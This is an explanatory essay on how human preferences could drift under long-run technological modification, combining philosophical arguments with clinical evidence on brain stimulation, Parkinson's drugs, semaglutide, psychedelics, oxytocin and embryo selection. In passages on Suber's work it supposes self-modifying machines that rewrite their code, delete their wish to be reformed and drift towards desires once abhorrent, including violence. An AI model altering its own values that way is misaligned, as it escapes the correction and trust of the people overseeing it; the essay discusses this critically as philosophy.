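# Preference drift in humans under long-run technological modification

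## What is preference drift, and how could technology cause it?

Preference drift is a change in what people want that builds up over time without anyone having chosen the end point. Preferences have always shifted with age, upbringing and culture. Technology could also allow direct modification, which changes what people want by acting on the brain, body or genes rather than through argument and experience. If many generations used it, small changes could add up to very large ones.

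Suppose a woman holds grudges for longer than she would like, so she takes a safe drug that makes her slightly more forgiving. Her marriage improves, and she is glad she took it. Her children grow up in a forgiving household, see what the drug did for her, and choose a slightly higher dose. Their children do the same. Nobody deceives or forces anyone, and each generation approves of its own small increase. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, her descendants immediately forgive a man who has beaten their child, and calling the police would seem odd to them. They are content with how they are, but if the woman could see them, she would say she never wanted this.

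It is hard to say at which dose something went wrong. Perhaps nothing did, and her descendants understand something about punishment that she missed.

### Preferences, values and desires about desires

A preference is a disposition to choose or want one thing over another, such as letting an insult go rather than returning it. A value is a preference that a person endorses and uses to judge other preferences. The woman values forgiveness if she thinks well of her forgiving impulses and badly of her vengeful ones. Before the drug, she wanted revenge and wished she didn't. That wish was a higher-order desire, a desire about her own desires. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) takes this distinction from Harry Frankfurt and illustrates it with an alcoholic who wants to drink and also wants to lose that desire.

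Glover (1984) and Suber (2002) both argue that the power to modify desires directly would amplify whatever balance of desires a person already has, and so would not necessarily serve higher-order desires about what kind of person to be. In *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, Glover imagines people who can switch their own desires on and off by stimulating points in the brain. A husband who wants to be faithful might switch off his desire for another woman, but he might equally switch off his desire to be faithful. Because the technique eliminates whichever desire is weaker at the moment of decision, strong-willed people would become more strong-willed and impulsive people more impulsive. Suber makes the same point about intelligent machines that can rewrite their own code. A "reform-averse" machine, whose craving outweighs its wish to be cured, may use this power to delete the wish, along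 with the guilt.

### Learning, growth, drift and lock-in

Some apparent changes of preference are only changes of belief. Nora Ammann's essay *Premise one* (2023), which argues that human values are malleable, gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains some. When she finds the box empty, she loses interest in it but likes chocolate as much as before. Chocolate is a terminal value for her, something she wants for its own sake, while the box had only instrumental value as a way to get chocolate.

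Ammann distinguishes this from cases where the values themselves change. A new value can replace an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally. It can join the old ones, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. Or a value can become more refined, as when a woman who understood honesty as not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts a change as real only if the person's values could have developed differently. The woman might instead have started to care whether people act honestly from virtue or from duty. If only one outcome had been possible, it would be more accurate to say that a fixed, hidden value had unfolded.

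Many such changes are what people ordinarily call moral growth. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person tries to acquire a value she does not yet fully grasp. She might, for example, work at becoming courageous before she can see all that is good in courage. People can foresee less in what L. A. Paul calls "transformative experiences". Those who become parents often find that their values have changed in ways they could not have anticipated, and most of them do not regret it.

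Growth differs from drift because a person who aspires to change has at least a partial view of the destination and can check her progress against it. Nobody in the story of the drug had any view of where the twentieth generation would end up. But a long drift could consist entirely of steps that each looked like growth. Suber calls this "desire surfing". A machine revises its code to pursue desire A, and a side effect of the revision is that it now wants B. It revises its code again to pursue B and comes to want C. Suber thinks some of these changes deserve respect as learning, as when a machine looks for the secret of joy and concludes that tranquillity is better. Others do not look like learning, as when a machine tries to make itself less narcissistic, botches the job and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. He sees no reason why the series should stop, or why it should avoid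 desires that the machine would earlier have found abhorrent.

This is stepwise endorsement, in which those living just before each change approve of it, though the first of them might reject the final result. Suber thinks that consent at every step removes much of the basis for condemning the outcome, provided that no one else is harmed. He points out that plenty of sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. In a note, he allows an exception for cases where the machine wants B only because it operated on itself clumsily while under the influence of A, since its later "consents" may rest on a mistake.

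That exception applies more widely than its place in a note suggests, because every generation after the first chooses its dose with a mind that earlier doses helped to shape. The argument from consent also weakens when applied to many lives instead of one. Suber's machine consents for itself at each stage, but the forgiving woman never consented for her descendants, and they never agreed to the upbringing that made the next dose attractive. Ordinary parents also shape their children without consent, so this does not show that the drug is wrong, only that consent alone cannot justify it.

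Value lock-in is the opposite of drift, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. Drift can end in lock-in if people whose values have drifted far then fix whatever values they have reached.

### Should only instrumental values change?

A common objection is that the whole problem confuses instrumental values with terminal ones. Instrumental values ought to change as people learn more about what leads to what. But no fact about the world can show that a person is mistaken to want something for its own sake, and by her current values she has every reason to go on wanting it, because she is less likely to bring it about if she stops. Expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, similarly treats any change of values as undesirable or as a failure of rationality, as Ammann notes. On this view, the woman's family should have worked out what they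 wanted for its own sake, protected that, and let everything else change.

Human values do not divide cleanly into these two categories. Thirst, for example, is terminal in one sense, because the body treats drinking as urgent whatever else is going on, and dying people still ask for water. In the biological sense, it is a means of staying alive, and many people would happily give it up if something else kept them hydrated. Religious believers present the opposite case, since many want, for its own sake, to become people with different wants.

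Ammann adds two arguments against explaining changes in preference by a deeper value that stayed the same. First, one can always find such a value by saying that the box was for the sake of chocolate, chocolate for the sake of tasty food, and tasty food for the sake of pleasure. Because this method can accommodate every possible change, it explains none of them. Second, the deeper the supposed value, the less it helps anyone predict what a person will prefer. If Garry comes to love poetry, one can insist that he was seeking pleasure all along, but that doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz.

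Because human minds are limited, people also keep meeting situations on which they have no stance yet, and new technology creates many of them. Ammann cites contraception, which raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not had to settle. Anyone who claims that people already held latent answers to these questions must assume that they had a complete picture of the world in advance.

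These replies succeed against the strict version of the objection, since nobody can protect a list of terminal values that is impossible to write down. They do not show that all values are equally fit for revision. Ammann accepts that some values are deeper than others and change less easily. A more modest objector could still ask for much stronger reasons before anyone edits the deeper ones.

### The routes of change

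Suber distinguishes the depth of a method for changing a mind from its precision, and observes that the two vary independently. Caffeine is shallow, brain surgery can go very deep but is crude, and editing the source code of an intelligent program would be both deep and precise. He expects precise tools to arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, because manipulating parts of a brain is easier than understanding a brain. If he is right, people will for a time be able to make precise changes to a mind with only a rough idea of the results.

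The table roughly compares six routes. The last two are speculative because no existing brain–computer link rewrites desires and nobody has uploaded a mind (copied it into software).

| Route | Speed | Precision | Inheritance | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and persuasion | Hours to centuries | Low, though tailored messages may raise it | None by birth; spreads through upbringing and imitation | Mixed; early upbringing can last a lifetime |
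| Drugs | Minutes to months | Low; most act on many brain circuits at once | None; each generation must take them anew | Usually good, by stopping the dose |
| Brain stimulation | Seconds to months | Good as to place, poor as to effect on values | None | Usually good, by switching off |
| Genetic selection and editing | One generation per step | Low for preferences, which depend on many genes | Yes | Poor; needs further intervention in later generations |
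| Brain–computer links | Possibly seconds | Unknown | None by birth; linked people might share changes directly | Unknown; the brain may adapt to the link |
| Uploading | Possibly immediate | Exact as to code, unknown as to effect | Every copy carries the change | Easy in principle, from a saved version |

Genetic selection differs from the other methods because it shifts a population's preferences without changing any existing person's. Parents choose among possible children, so different people are born. Glover doubts that the line between genes and environment is firm, which weakens the case for treating genetic selection as dangerous and the other methods as safe. The effects of upbringing can be very lasting, and the difference may only be one of degree. He also questions whether irreversibility is what troubles people, since parents who encourage kindness would hardly stop if they became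 so good at it that their children could no longer be cruel.

One route can also lead to another. A woman who takes a drug for some years and comes to value forgiveness above everything else might then select embryos likely to be forgiving. Even if she could easily stop taking the drug, it would have helped lead her to a choice that is hard to reverse.

Even a perfect way to reverse a change in preferences might go unused. Suber considers a machine that keeps a backup of itself, alters its own desires, and is pleased with the result. An outsider who restored the backup would be overriding the machine's competent judgement, much like someone who "deprogrammed" a convert to another religion. The machine could avoid this problem by authorising the restoration beforehand or by setting a time limit on its changes. Without such an arrangement, the change is motivationally irreversible, meaning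 that it could technically be undone but the changed person does not want to undo it.

Present-day drugs, implants and embryo tests can alter preferences only modestly. Looking back on his book, Glover remarked that the genetic questions it raised had become real much faster than its questions about the brain.

### How the question developed

C. S. Lewis expressed an early form of this worry in his 1943 lectures, *The Abolition of Man*. He argued that power over human nature would in practice be the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. Glover was far more sympathetic to change. After weighing the objections to genetic engineering, he said that for the rest of his book he would not count the mere fact that something was a change as an objection to it. He worried instead about how people would decide. The advocates of each new technique can point to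 a definite gain, such as less crime, while their opponents have only a vague unease, so a society could move "by easy stages" to a world that none of its members would have chosen at the start. He was nearly as worried that an undiscriminating ban would deprive future generations of things they would have greatly valued. He proposed thinking about extreme cases early, before the small decisions had accumulated.

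Suber applied the problem to a single agent. He wrote mainly about machines, because the depth, precision and possible benefits of reprogramming are easier to grasp than those of drugs or surgery. He expected machines to face the problem sooner, but said humans would face it too once their tools for modifying themselves were advanced enough.

Competition, which is missing from the discussion so far, is central to Kaj Sotala's undated essay *Technology will destroy human nature*. Sotala begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the procedure. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a molecule of 4,500 bases had shrunk to about 220, having lost everything it didn't need to replicate in a dish. Sotala thinks that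 human traits such as storytelling, friendship and separate individual minds likewise depend on constraints, and that technology is removing those constraints one at a time.

Two of the essay's examples show how preferences could drift within a person and across a population. In one, a person on a bad day adjusts her brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less off-putting, and she adjusts her brain again. In the other, uploaded minds copy themselves far faster than people have children, and the minds best at acquiring hardware come to outnumber the rest. The population's preferences drift because its membership changes, even if no individual changes what she wants.

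The RNA is a weak guide to how far this would go, because it only had to replicate, while human societies have so far tended to reward people who co-operate, trade and invent. The outcome is "inevitable", as Sotala claims, rather than just "possible", only if competition stays fierce for a very long time and no institution restrains it. Sotala mentions Nick Bostrom's proposal for a single world-wide decision-making body that could control evolution, and expects it to fail, but gives no argument why.

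Writers on the subject often conflate three questions. The first is about harm, namely whether people can change their preferences greatly without being worse off, and who should judge this if their standards change too. The forgiving woman and her descendants would give different answers. The second is about the default, meaning what happens to preferences if nobody sets out to steer them. Even if she had thrown the drug away, upbringing, persuasion and natural selection would still have influenced her descendants, so it is far from clear that any policy leaves human preferences alone. The third is about feedback, meaning whether one change in preferences encourages the next. In the story, each dose made the next one look more reasonable. Someone could believe that the twentieth generation is better off than the first and still find this alarming, because the same process could have led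 the family to a dreadful outcome and removed any wish to reverse it.

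## How far can drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection change what people want?

Doctors already prescribe drugs and implant electrodes that change what some patients want, usually as a side effect of treating something else. Some people with Parkinson's disease have become compulsive gamblers on tablets meant to help them move, and some people who take weekly injections to lose weight find they also care less about alcohol. The drug in the story made people steadily more forgiving, which no existing drug does.

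Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection might change people's appetites, personality or values. Appetites are how strongly food, sex, alcohol or gambling attracts someone. Personality is a fairly stable pattern of feeling and behaviour, which psychologists often describe with five traits: neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The evidence for change is strong for appetites, mixed for personality and very thin for values.

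### Stimulating the brain for pleasure

Wireheading is the use of artificial brain stimulation to produce pleasure. The idea goes back to the mid-1950s, when Olds and Milner discovered that rats would electrically stimulate certain regions of their own brains (*Heroin and its metabolites*).

Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. According to the extracts in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), a blog post about the case, she used the stimulator all day at the worst times and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial, tampered with the device to get more current, and continued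 despite episodes of a racing heart. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

The philosopher Fabiano (2020) cites this case in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* to show that people who control such an electrode "will compulsively self-stimulate and rapidly develop apathy towards everything else". One patient cannot support a claim about what people in general will do, and Portenoy and colleagues concluded only that deep brain stimulation has a potential for addiction. The patient also was not apathetic about everything else, since she still cared enough about the rest of her life to ask others to take the stimulator away. At least some of the time, she wanted to be rid of the craving, but she kept giving in to it. Unlike Glover's imaginary husband, she could not switch off that wish too,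 so she remained in conflict with herself.

In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath tried to redirect the sexual preference of a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had repeatedly been hospitalized with suicidal depression. Heath tested whether pleasurable brain stimulation would encourage the man to have sex with a female prostitute, and it apparently did. Mind Hacks calls the study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy. The study is also poor evidence of a changed preference, because a sexual encounter arranged by a doctor doesn't show whom the man would have desired after he left the hospital.

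### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Surgeons now implant electrodes mainly to treat the tremor, stiffness and slow movement of Parkinson's disease. A device like a pacemaker sends pulses to a small region deep in the brain, most often the subthalamic nucleus. Circuits involved in emotion and impulse control run close to those for movement, so the pulses may plausibly sometimes affect personality.

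In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) found some signs of personality change in 40 patients tested before surgery and again three months afterwards. The patients had become more impulsive and less persistent. Close relatives also reported that the patients thought less about consequences before acting. *Becoming more oneself?* notes in a summary of the study that the patients themselves reported no change on this point.

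Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) report a more reassuring result in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, they asked patients at the Cleveland Clinic to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or independence. Patients and their care partners rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery, and again six and twelve months after it. By the patients' own ratings, 23 of the 49 who completed the study had clearly gained in at least one of these characteristics by six months, and only 4 had clearly declined. The care partners' ratings were similar, with 21 patients gaining and 4 declining.

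The study was prospective, so it did not rely on patients' memories of what they were like before. But it had no comparison group of patients without implants, and it fixed each patient's list of valued characteristics at the start. If a man valued his kindness before the operation and stopped caring about it afterwards, his score would show only whether he was still kind. Because the researchers asked about traits that patients already had and feared losing, the ratings could easily miss new desires.

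Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* and found very little evidence that broad personality traits change. Most studies were too small to detect any but large effects, and only one was a randomised trial. Fewer studies looked at everyday life, but these found somewhat consistent signs that patients became better able to work, socialise and enjoy their leisure. Interview findings were more varied, with some patients feeling more like themselves and others feeling estranged from themselves.

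The effect of the electrode is hard to separate from that of the disease. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 patients with implants and their close relatives compared the patient's personality before and after treatment. Twelve patients reported becoming less extraverted and 11 more neurotic. But 15 patients who had no electrodes and received medicine through a pump reported broadly similar changes. Both groups had a disease that gets worse with time, and both were judging the past from memory.

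*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had implants and drugs with 23 who had drugs alone. Only extraversion differed, with average scores of 23.0 and 27.6 respectively. But the patients with implants had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with fewer than 9 for the others, and nobody had measured their personalities before surgery.

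Some sceptics think that philosophers have exaggerated the importance of a few striking cases. The reported changes come from studies of just 168 patients, they argue, while about 150,000 people have had deep brain stimulation. That comparison is misleading, because nobody asked the other patients whether they had changed. When some of these sceptics interviewed patients themselves, 47 per cent reported some form of self-estrangement. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues argue that the concern is exaggerated but not baseless. That seems right. Most patients probably do not undergo a large change of personality, but some do, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

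A change after surgery may also undo an earlier one. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of studies on carers, describes an Australian study by Thomson that followed 11 patients and their carers from before the operation until nine months after it. Parkinson's disease had already altered the patients' personalities, and the implant helped to restore some patients' earlier personalities. Someone who met a patient only after he fell ill could therefore see an increase in energy as drift, while his wife, who knew him before, could see it as recovery.

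Surgeons have also used brain stimulation to treat problem behaviour itself. *Treating Aggression and Self-destructive Behaviors by Stimulating the Nucleus Accumbens* reports on six patients whose aggression had not responded to at least five years of other treatment. Two were adults who could not legally decide for themselves, so their parents consented for them. In such cases the patient's own higher-order desire doesn't set the direction of change.

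### New urges on Parkinson's drugs

The clearest evidence that a drug can create strong new desires comes from dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine. Doctors prescribe them to improve movement in Parkinson's disease. Some patients then develop an impulse-control disorder, usually compulsive gambling, sexual behaviour, shopping or eating.

The largest survey, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that a manufacturer supported the survey and that researchers interviewed patients selected at random during scheduled clinic visits. They found an impulse control disorder in 17.1 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent of the rest. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020)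 found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9 per cent.

These surveys count only people who have a disorder at the time, so they miss those who had one earlier or will develop one later. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients, most of whom used dopamine agonists at some point. Over five years, about 46 per cent developed an impulse-control disorder. The disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist, though the plausible range was 1.8 to 10 times. Rates also depend on how researchers look for the disorders. In the ICARUS study, re-analysed in *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, between 26.5 and 29.3 per cent of patients had such a disorder at any given time over two years.

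None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, but there are good reasons to think the drugs cause most of the difference. Corvol and colleagues found that higher doses and longer treatment went with more disorders, and that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. The same compulsions appear in people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs or a pituitary tumour, which makes Parkinson's disease itself a less likely explanation.

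The new desires can be oddly specific. *True vignettes*, a collection of clinical anecdotes, describes a woman who went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines fascinating. She bought a second so that she would not have to carry the first one upstairs, then a third for her son and a small handheld one. She thought her interest was bizarre, and she could judge it that way because her values had not changed along with her desires.

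Other patients are less detached. In *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, a woman who masturbated up to ten times a day said that the more she did it, the more she wanted it. This is a small feedback loop within one appetite, whereas Fabiano worries about feedback loops in what people want to want. Patients often hide or play down their compulsions, so doctors need to ask their friends and families. It is hard to tell from this evidence how many patients disapprove of a new urge, how many are merely embarrassed by it, and how many enjoy it and don't want anyone to interfere.

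The usual treatment is to reduce or stop the agonist. The urges fade after stopping, but *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* warns that either step can bring on a withdrawal syndrome and make movement worse. A patient might therefore keep taking a drug that makes him gamble because he needs it to walk.

### Quieter appetites on weight-loss drugs

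GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitate a gut hormone that helps people feel full. Many users say they think about food much less, and some say the same about alcohol.

Hendershot and colleagues (2025) tested semaglutide's effect on drinking in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*. Their 48 participants had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. The researchers randomly gave them low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. In a laboratory session where alcohol was available, those on semaglutide drank less, by about half a standard deviation (−0.48). They also reported less weekly craving (−0.39) and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank (−0.41), but they did not drink on fewer days.

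The trial was small and short, and an earlier one gave a weaker result. Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people with alcohol use disorder either the older GLP-1 drug exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks. Overall, exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days. It seemed to help participants with obesity, but that was an exploratory finding in a small subgroup.

The effect on appetite for food is much better established, and it appears to last only as long as the treatment. Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed 327 people from a large weight-loss trial for a year after treatment ended. Those who had taken semaglutide regained, on average, two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Weight is only an indirect measure of desire, but this result is hard to explain without a return of appetite.

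Semaglutide may weaken a craving that some drinkers, like Suber's alcoholic, would rather not have. Dopamine agonists more often give people cravings they never asked for. Both kinds of drug act on desires whether or not the person endorses them. Someone who loved cooking and lost interest in food on semaglutide would have lost something she valued.

### Antidepressants and psilocybin

People with depression tend to describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn, so their personality scores should improve when any treatment lifts their mood. Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*, tried to separate this effect from any direct effect of an antidepressant on personality. They randomly assigned 240 adults with major depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. They compared patients on paroxetine with patients on the placebo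 whose depression had improved by the same amount. The paroxetine patients' neuroticism had fallen 6.8 times as much, and their extraversion had risen 3.5 times as much.

These ratios look very large partly because personality hardly changed on the placebo. The comparison also lasted only eight weeks. Still, it suggests that the drug affected personality directly instead of merely relieving depression. The trial did not settle whether the change would last after people stopped taking the drug.

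Fabiano notes that antidepressants and drugs for attention disorders already have a modest but measurable effect on moral traits, which matters because so many people take these drugs. His definition of deep moral enhancement covers both large changes in one person's traits and small changes that alter the normal range of human variation when enough people undergo them. Antidepressants fall outside the definition because people don't take them to become morally better. But their use shows that a large share of a society can take a mildly personality-altering drug without anyone deciding to change the society's character.

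Psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", differs from these drugs because a single dose may have effects that last long after it has left the body. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) studied 52 healthy volunteers who took a high dose in a supervised session. Openness rose among the 30 or so who had a powerful mystical experience, and it was still above its starting level more than a year later. The other volunteers showed no comparable rise. The participants were self-selected and many already had a spiritual practice, so other people might respond differently.

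Psychedelics may also change beliefs about the nature of the mind. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann et al., 2021) surveyed 866 people who were planning to attend psychedelic ceremonies. Afterwards, participants had moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards views such as panpsychism, which holds that mind is present throughout nature. Much of the shift remained six months later. The survey had no control group, and people who book psychedelic retreats may already be moving towards such beliefs. But the researchers saw a similar shift in a small randomised trial that compared psilocybin with an antidepressant.

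Nayak and colleagues (2024) followed 657 people through a psychedelic experience and found that afterwards they attributed more consciousness to animals, plants and other things, but mostly did not switch between atheism and religious belief. By Ammann's distinction, these changes in belief need not change terminal values. For example, a man who concludes that trees are conscious may stop felling them because he always cared about conscious beings.

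### The search for a co-operation drug

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between mothers and babies, once looked like the closest thing to the drug in the story. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or placebo before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin handed over everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo. Philosophers soon began citing the hormone as early evidence that drugs could make people more moral.

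Later work complicated this. De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 and 2011 that oxytocin made Dutch men favour members of their own group, sometimes at the expense of outsiders. Fabiano draws on a wider literature in which groups that co-operate closely among themselves tend to co-operate least with other groups. If so, a drug could make everyone kinder to their neighbours while worsening conflict between nations.

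Later studies failed to confirm oxytocin's original effect on trust. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) combined the attempts to repeat the trust experiment and found an overall effect that they could not distinguish from zero. Declerck and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger replication with 677 participants, after publishing their plan in advance, and also found no overall effect on trust. Lane and colleagues (2016) pooled their own laboratory's oxytocin studies, including unpublished ones, and found no reliable effect, which suggests that journals had been selecting positive results that arose by chance.

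The findings that oxytocin increases group bias come from the same period and the same kind of small experiment as the findings that it increases trust, so they should be treated with similar caution.

The evidence on serotonin, another brain chemical, is also preliminary. Fabiano lists studies in which raising it made people more likely to co-operate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Lowering it made people less co-operative in the game and more inclined to take too much from a shared resource. Even if these findings, which Fabiano calls tentative, hold up, a change in behaviour over a few rounds of a laboratory game is far from a lasting change in how someone treats other people.

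### Selecting and editing genes

Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos using polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. Companies in the United States sell these scores, and some offer predictions of intelligence. Personality is harder to predict. Schwaba and colleagues (2025) analysed data from at least several hundred thousand people for each of the five main personality traits and found that common genetic variants accounted for only about 5 to 9 per cent of the differences between people in each trait.

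The likely gain from choosing an embryo follows from a short formula:

gain ≈ E(n) × √(R² ÷ 2)

The gain is in standard deviations of the trait. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score can predict. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people. E(n) is how far the best of n embryos should lie above their average, and for five embryos it is about 1.16.

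Suppose parents want an agreeable child and choose the highest-scoring of five healthy embryos, using a genetic score that captures everything common variants can reveal about the trait. If the score explains 5% of the variance in agreeableness, the expected gain is 0.18 standard deviations, and if it explains 9%, the expected gain is 0.25. A gain in this range would move an average child from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 57th and the 60th. Real scores predict less than this, and many couples have fewer than five usable embryos.

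Estimates for other traits are similarly modest. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that parents could expect to gain about 2.5 IQ points over their average embryo by choosing the one with the highest score. They also tested the method on 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only 7 families.

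Gene editing could in principle do more than genetic selection, because it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, but he had altered a single gene to try to prevent HIV infection. Nobody has publicly reported the birth of a child whose genes were edited to change behaviour. Schwaba and colleagues found more than 1,200 variants linked to personality, each with a tiny effect, so a noticeable change would require many accurate edits. Many of these variants probably affect other traits too.

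Single genes can have large effects on behaviour, but most known examples involve damage. Brunner and colleagues (1993) described a Dutch family in which several men lacked a working copy of the MAOA gene. The men had mild intellectual disability and were prone to impulsive aggression.

Unlike the effects of any drug discussed here, the small effects of genetic selection can add up over generations. If every couple chose the most agreeable of five embryos, and each choice yielded the lower figure of 0.18 standard deviations, average agreeableness would rise by about 3.6 standard deviations in twenty generations. Fewer than one person in 5,000 is that agreeable today. This calculation is generous because it assumes that all parents use IVF and select for the same trait for five centuries. The scores would also become less accurate as the population changed.

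### Appetites, personality and values

| Treatment | What changed | After treatment | What patients thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine agonists | Appetite for gambling, sex, shopping or food | Urges gradually faded | Some found them bizarre; many hid or played them down |
| Semaglutide | Appetite for food and probably alcohol | Most of the lost weight returned; effect on drinking unknown | Dieters wanted the change; the drinkers had not sought treatment |
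| Deep brain stimulation | Personality, in an unknown share of patients | Doctors can adjust or remove the device; little evidence on what then happens to personality | Most kept or gained the traits they valued; some felt estranged |
| Paroxetine | Neuroticism and extraversion | Unknown | Not measured |
| Psilocybin | Openness, and some beliefs about the mind | Openness stayed higher for over a year in some volunteers | Mostly favourable |

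No study in the table clearly demonstrates a change of values. Researchers would have to show that a person had come to endorse something new for its own sake, that she used it to judge her other desires, and that the change did not simply result from a new belief. In the research on implants, the nearest attempt is a study, included in a review by Wilt and colleagues, of how important patients considered their goals for work, leisure and social life. Some goals became more important after surgery and others less. But a man who can hold a paintbrush again has an obvious reason to care more about painting, even if his deeper values have not changed.

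The woman with the vacuum cleaners and the woman with the electrode both had powerful new desires but still judged them by their old standards, at least some of the time. This is weak evidence that values are hard to change, because hardly anyone has looked for changes in values, and people whose standards had shifted along with their desires would be less likely to complain to a doctor. Relying on complaints is risky, since Pham and colleagues' patients did not notice changes that their relatives noticed.

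Another difficulty is that the longest of the drug and implant studies followed patients for about five years, a fifth of a generation. Merner and colleagues designed their study to detect an average change of about half a standard deviation, so it would probably miss a change of a tenth. Twenty changes of that smaller size in the same direction would total two standard deviations if they accumulated. They might not, because the brain could adapt, the effect could level off, or a later generation could decide to go no further. A nine-week trial cannot show which of these would happen.

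In clinical studies, too, a few changed people live among many unchanged ones. A patient with a brain implant may think less before acting, but his wife remembers how he used to be and his doctor can turn down the current. If the whole population had the same implant, his wife and doctor would have it too.

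## How much do human values change without direct modification?

Human values change even without direct modification. When the World Values Survey was first conducted in Australia, in the early 1980s, 39 per cent of respondents named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18 per cent did. If everyone in a country took the same personality-altering drug, this kind of ordinary change would make it hard to tell how much the drug had changed the country's values. Judging the effects of direct modification therefore requires knowing how far values change without it and what, if anything, limits that change.

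### Change within one life

Personality changes a good deal between adolescence and old age. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen going on sixty six*, compared 1,795 Americans' personality test scores from high school with their scores 50 years later. The correlation averaged only 0.31, even after correction for measurement error. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that early rank didn't help predict later rank. Average scores also moved by about half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity.

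*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* covers a longer span and reports even less stability. Teachers rated pupils at about age 14, and the former pupils and people who knew them rated the same characteristics at about age 77. None of the positive correlations between the early and late ratings was statistically significant. The change of raters may partly explain this, since a teacher and a pensioner can mean different things by "conscientious". After adjusting for who did the rating, the researchers estimated correlations above 0.2 for conscientiousness and for stability of mood.

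Researchers have rarely followed people's values over long periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* lists only two earlier studies that cover a long stretch of adulthood. One of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), surveyed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 seven times between 2008 and 2020. It compared how each person ranked nine broad values, such as security, achievement and hedonism, at the start and the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. Rankings were most stable among Baby-boomers (0.64) and least stable among Millennials (0.48).

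These figures probably exaggerate how much people changed. Leijen and colleagues also ranked the participants by how much they cared about each value. The correlation between the 2008 and 2020 rankings averaged 0.44, but it was only 0.53 even between 2008 and 2009. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must be noise, such as people answering carelessly or reading a question differently on another day. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.83 over the whole period.

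The other long study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), found that adults' values tend to change in a common direction. It followed 1,209 highly educated German peace activists for 18 years and used a 26-year survey of 19,566 people from the general population. Up to about age 40, people came to care more about others' welfare and about security and tradition, and less about success and status.

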